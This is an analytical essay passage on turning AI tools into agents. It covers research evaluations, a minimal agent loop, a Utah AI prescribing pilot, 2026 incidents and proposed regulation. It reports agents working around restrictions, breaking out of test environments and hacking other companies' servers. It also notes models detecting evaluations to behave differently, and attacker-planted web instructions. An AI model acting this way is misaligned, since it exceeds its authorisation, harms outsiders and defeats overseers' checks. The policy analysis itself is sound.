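Google DeepMind's hurricane model was among the best guides to storms in the 2026 season, and it only makes predictions. It learned from records of past weather and storms. A storm doesn't react to its forecast, so learning by trial and error in the world would not have helped the model. Choosing which data to collect could still help, for instance by sending a research aircraft to measure the part of a storm where the forecast is most uncertain. But the model could suggest a flight, and a person could decide whether to send the aircraft.

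Forecasts of politics and business depend more on finding recent information. Turtel and colleagues' model received only a fixed set of headlines and was less accurate than Polymarket's prices. Bettors there can look for whatever information they think is missing, but the prices also combine the judgments of many people with money at stake, so the gap doesn't show how much the model would have gained from searching. Han and colleagues' models improved from round to round in FutureWorld, but they could search in every round, so the improvement came from the training.

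Researchers could make a direct comparison by giving one model the same questions three times: with no articles, with a fixed set of articles, and with the ability to search an archive that ends on the forecast date. Letting it search the live web would spoil the test because it might find the outcome. If the model did as well with the fixed set as with free search, a person or an ordinary program could collect the articles, and the model would never need to act.

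### A model that chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an AI can do research by advice alone. The AI under test, called the Researcher, described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed AI, called the Coder, wrote and ran the programs. The eight tasks came from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each run allowed 40 hours of computation on one graphics processor. At least two human experts attempted each task through the same Coder, and the best human attempt served as the comparison.

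If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model would be twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The Researcher was the planning half of an agent, although it looks like a tool because it produced only text. A tool leaves every decision to people, but the Researcher decided which experiments to run and when to stop them. Another AI carried out its instructions, and automatic monitors only checked that both followed the rules.

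It could be turned into a tool with only a modest delay. If a run included 50 experiments and a person took 15 minutes to approve each one, approval would take 12.5 hours. Each run could last up to 120 hours, so the approvals might fit within that limit without using any more computation. The main difficulty would be finding someone who understood the experiments well enough to give meaningful approval.

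The same study tested whether a model does better when it carries out its own experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 times when it wrote and ran the code itself, a difference well within the margin of error. Writing and running the code itself halved the cost but made no clear difference to how well the model chose experiments.

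The results of the experiments mattered much more. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed only about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. They still had to run experiments to find out what worked. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the scores in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

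Models look weaker when they have to judge research without trying anything. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time and random guessing 50%. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. These tests don't isolate the effect of feedback, because they also measure a different skill. *TASTE* also scores models on agreement with researchers, who may be wrong.

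TasteVal has limits too. Its tasks were easy to score, and none of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, though none of the human submissions did either. The study can't show whether a pure predictor could have done as well as Opus 5.5, because today's leading models have all had reinforcement training.

### What the gains need

The table separates what each gain appears to require.

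| Gain | Reinforcement training | Acting during the task | A goal beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting hurricanes | No | No | No |
| Reliable maths answers | Yes, in the model or its teacher | No | No |
| Questions that need linked searches | Helps somewhat | Yes | No |
| Recovering from errors in long tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choosing experiments efficiently | Unknown | Yes, though others can run them | No |

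The last column lists what developers had to supply, not what the finished models contained. No reward in these experiments depended on anything that happened after the task ended. Training could still have produced a lasting goal by accident, and test scores wouldn't reveal it. The risk seems greatest for long tasks, where training rewards a model for persisting.

Gwern is therefore right that a system that is never allowed to choose anything will be worse at many kinds of thinking. But developers can allow most of the useful choices without letting a model learn from its effects on people. They can reward it for matching stored answers and let it practise searching a closed archive, as Zhai and colleagues did with a search tool that always returned the same text for the same query. An oracle's builders would have to give up more in fields where a model can learn only from many trials in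 the real world, such as persuading customers or running a business. Training in those fields would also reward the model most directly for influencing people.

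## How far tools have become agents in practice, and what could stop it

Anyone who can send questions to a capable model can turn it into an agent with a scaffold of a few lines, which keeps notes and feeds the result of each step back to the model:

```
notes = the task
repeat
    reply = model(notes + "What next?")
    if reply is "finished", stop
    result = run(reply)
    notes = notes + reply + result
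```

If the task is to find and fix the reason a shop's website rejects some orders, the model might first reply with a command that opens the error log. Later replies might be commands to open the file that checks postcodes, correct it and run the tests. The notes contain the goal and the memory, and `run` carries out the actions. Replacing `run(reply)` with `show(reply)` would turn the agent back into a tool of the kind Karnofsky proposed.

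A programmer can write a simple version in an afternoon without retraining the model. Running it costs more than asking a single question, because the model rereads the notes at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for), the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 tokens over a 50-step task, or about 1.3 million. At $2 per million tokens, that costs about $2.55. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Nearly all the expense of an agent goes into the model, which a company that builds an oracle has already paid for.

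### From GPT-3 to the agents of 2026

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, and within weeks someone had apparently connected it to a command line and tried to make it work on its own. In December 2021, OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. ChatGPT gained plugins for outside services in March 2023. The same month, a programmer released Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop much like the one above.

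Auto-GPT drew a large audience but often got stuck in loops. Some people who had followed the debate since Karnofsky's essay took such failures as evidence that the theorists had been wrong. Others replied that the first public attempts were a poor guide to later ones. The second group was right about what later agents would be able to do. Anthropic released a Claude model that could operate a mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July, and by the end of 2025 Staufer and colleagues could list thirty widely used agents.

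The basic loop changed much less over those years than the models did. In a 50-step task where any error is fatal, raising the share of correct steps from 95% to 99.5% raises the success rate from about 8% to about 78%. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make a useless agent useful without any change to the scaffold.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length rose from a few seconds for GPT-3 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about nine hours by December 2026, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.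 A computer can score most of these tasks, and a success rate of one half is far too low for work that nobody checks. But the AI researcher that Jaffe and Sherburn tested could work for up to 120 hours without anyone approving its experiments.

### Demand and promotion

Developers have promoted agents heavily, which makes it harder to tell how much their customers wanted them. The online material for If Anyone Builds It collects examples from 2025. In January, Altman wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its annual developer conference around the "age of AI agents", and xAI launched Grok 3 with a similar phrase. Google announced an agent that could watch a user do a task once and plan similar tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say there that users want agents and investors are excited about them, but conference slogans show only what companies hoped to sell.

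The agent loops that amateurs built in 2020 and 2023 are better evidence of demand, because large companies had few such products to sell at the time. Developers' use of their own agents is also evidence. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers boasted that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself, and one said they were working hard to automate their own job. The boast was good publicity, but a laboratory has little reason to use an agent that slows down its research.

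Revenue is weaker evidence of demand for agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. That total includes payments from people who only ask questions, and one subscription often covers both chat and agents. A company could measure demand directly by offering the same model at the same price in two versions, one that acts and one that displays its proposed actions for approval. It could then check which version customers still used after six months.

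### Loosening approval in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah shows how a tool can become an agent in stages, with a regulator's consent. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and takes a face scan, and within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News, in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), describes three stages:

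| Stage | Who decides | Physicians' checks |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Physicians | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | The AI | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | The AI | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The system is a tool in the first stage, because nothing happens until two people agree, and an agent in the second, although the model could be the same. The checks also serve a different purpose in the second stage, since a physician who reads a prescription a week later can correct a mistake but can't prevent it.

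An economic argument similar to Gwern's about waiting for approval applies here. The app costs at least $4.99 a month. If each review cost Nolla $5, the first stage would cost $10 per prescription, about two months' fees at that price. Routine sampling in the third stage would cost an average of 50 cents per prescription.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The agreement target is fairly demanding. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% over 100 prescriptions. But physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may agree too readily, as doctors did in the experiments with planted errors. The target for adverse events is weaker. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have about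 a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any of them.

The task's narrow scope probably protects patients more than these targets do. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A missed diagnosis is the more likely failure. If the AI mistook another skin condition for acne, the patient might get a cream that did nothing. With no side effect to report, the case would have only a 10% chance of being in the sample, though patients can message a physician at any time.

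Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. This safeguard doesn't depend on anyone reviewing prescriptions. The agreement lasts twelve months, and the state explicitly does not endorse the technology. Nolla may use the exemption only for services in its approved proposal, which the parties can amend in writing. Few agents face conditions like these. A software company, for example, usually doesn't need permission to stop reviewing its coding agent's changes.

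### The incidents of 2026

While Utah was loosening its checks, the largest developers were disclosing unauthorised actions by their agents. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Software that only displayed the models' replies could not have done any of this unless a person had acted on them, so the incidents support the basic case for tools.

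The summer's incidents seem to have affected lawmaking more than the use of agents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the US Senate about the "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. In November, three members of the House of Representatives outlined a bill, the SAFE AI Act. One of them complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

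There is less evidence that customers held back. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations but kept agents in its products. Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months, a period that coincides with some of the disclosures. But the figure doesn't separate agents from chat, and customers could have had many other reasons to spend less. Customers may have kept using agents because much of the harm fell on outsiders. A business that saves a week's work with a coding agent loses nothing when an AI developer's test model breaks into someone else's server.

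### Proposals to limit agency

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, made the broadest case for stopping at tools in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he proposes building only systems that lack at least one of the three. A program that is very good at predicting how proteins fold but does nothing else would be acceptable, as would a knowledgeable assistant that can't act alone. He also proposes that governments cap the computation used to train and run any one system, and that developers of systems with all three properties face strict liability, meaning that a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

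Every country able to build such systems would have to comply, along with chip makers and data centres. A single defector could gain an enormous commercial or military lead. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing a forbidden training run because it would need so many chips that they would be hard to hide. Aguirre's proposed limit is 10²⁷ operations. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips, if each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity. But an inspector who counts chips wouldn't notice someone running a permitted model in a loop. The cap limits how capable the resulting agent can be, but liability rules have to cover the loop itself.

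The SAFE AI Act would also impose liability, but it would permit agents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would cover a coding agent that breaks into a stranger's server, but not an agent that does what its user asked. A separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

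Liability works only if victims find out who harmed them. Suppose better controls would cost a developer $3 million and prevent $10 million of harm to outsiders. If victims can trace the harm only one time in five, the developer expects to pay $2 million in damages and saves $1 million by skipping the controls. Courts could correct this by awarding five times the damage in the cases they see, or the law could make developers keep records of what their agents do. Developers that can't afford the damages, or that American courts can't reach, would gain the most by ignoring the rule.

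Besides relying on lawsuits, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Rival bills would leave testing to independent organisations, which might find it harder to notice that a company had dropped a human check from its own research.

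The draft bill's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. If METR's old trend held, the length of task that an agent can complete would grow about sixfold in those 18 months.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model would have to accept shutdown, and fail at a task if completing it required breaking the rules. As of September 2026, Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it planned to use a revised version from 2027. The code doesn't bind other companies, so a rival whose agents finish more tasks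 could win customers from Microsoft, and Microsoft could rewrite the code in response.

Outsiders could check whether Microsoft's models follow the code by giving them tasks that are impossible within the rules and counting how often they cheat. However, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so models that score well might still cheat in ordinary use. The code also governs how agents behave, and nothing in it would stop Microsoft from building them.

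An agreement among developers would remove some of the pressure on each to drop human approval. Suppose two companies split a market equally while both require human approval. If one drops the requirement, it takes 80% of the customers. If both drop it, each has half the market again, but there are more accidents. Both companies would prefer an agreement to that result, but each could gain 30 percentage points of market share by breaking it first. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called in late 2026 for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", which suggests at least some developers would accept common rules.

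Customers would notice if the approval button disappeared from a product, but a breach inside a laboratory would be very hard to spot, since dropping approval there takes one line of code and may speed up research. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its letter that voluntary transparency covers only what companies allow. An agreement would need outside auditors who could read the logs. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but an auditor would still need a rule about approval to check against.

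### Agents with a predictor inside

A law that restricted the strongest models to answering questions might not prevent their use in agents. Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Their predictor gives only probabilities, but a small language model could suggest next steps, and a scaffold program could carry out whichever one the predictor rated most likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues count the predictor's lack of memory between questions as a protection, but the scaffold's notes would serve as memory.

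The guardrail wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it is also part of the scaffold. LawZero could enforce it for customers who reached the predictor through LawZero's servers, but someone with a copy of the model's parameters could write a scaffold without it. Even a well-meaning builder would face problems that the 2026 proof doesn't address, such as instructions an attacker hides in a web page for the agent to read.

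Some critics go further and argue that good tools make later agents more dangerous. If excellent forecasting and planning tools already exist, the first AI with goals of its own can consult them. This weakens an earlier hope that the first such AIs would be poor planners with little influence, which would give everyone time to learn from their failures. The situation is a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computers are already powerful enough to run a dangerous program that nobody has written yet.

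On this view, even some safety research could do harm. A technique that raised a tool's planning to human level would do little for people, who can already plan that well, but it would help an agent that couldn't. Proponents therefore suggest speeding up work on agents and slowing work on planning tools, so that agents with goals arrive while the tools are still weak.

That advice accepts a definite risk now to reduce an uncertain one later. It is also weaker in 2026, because developers put new models in scaffolds almost as soon as they release them, so a large overhang has no time to build up. The argument is much stronger against a ban on agents that left tools free to improve. The longer such a ban lasted, the more a defector would gain by breaking it. After ten years, a defector who added a loop to a tool would immediately have an agent ten years ahead of any that people had learned to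 manage. This is a reason to limit capability along with autonomy, as Aguirre proposes, and to let people study agents under controlled conditions in the meantime.

The most hopeful reply is that agents built on predictors may be easier to align with what people intend. A predictor that understands ordinary language can follow a goal written in the scaffold's first line, so developers don't have to teach it the goal through rewards. They can read the notes to see why the agent took each step, and can change its goal by editing the text. A text predictor may still imitate a character with wants of its own, but those wants should have little influence if the scaffold doesn't keep the predictor in the same role throughout a long task.

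This reply fits an agent built around Bengio's predictor better than the agents of 2026, whose models have had extensive reinforcement training and sometimes work around the instructions in their notes. It also doesn't help against a malicious user, who could replace an agent's goal with the same kind of edit a careful developer would use to correct it. Whoever runs a powerful predictor would therefore still have to control who can put it in a loop.
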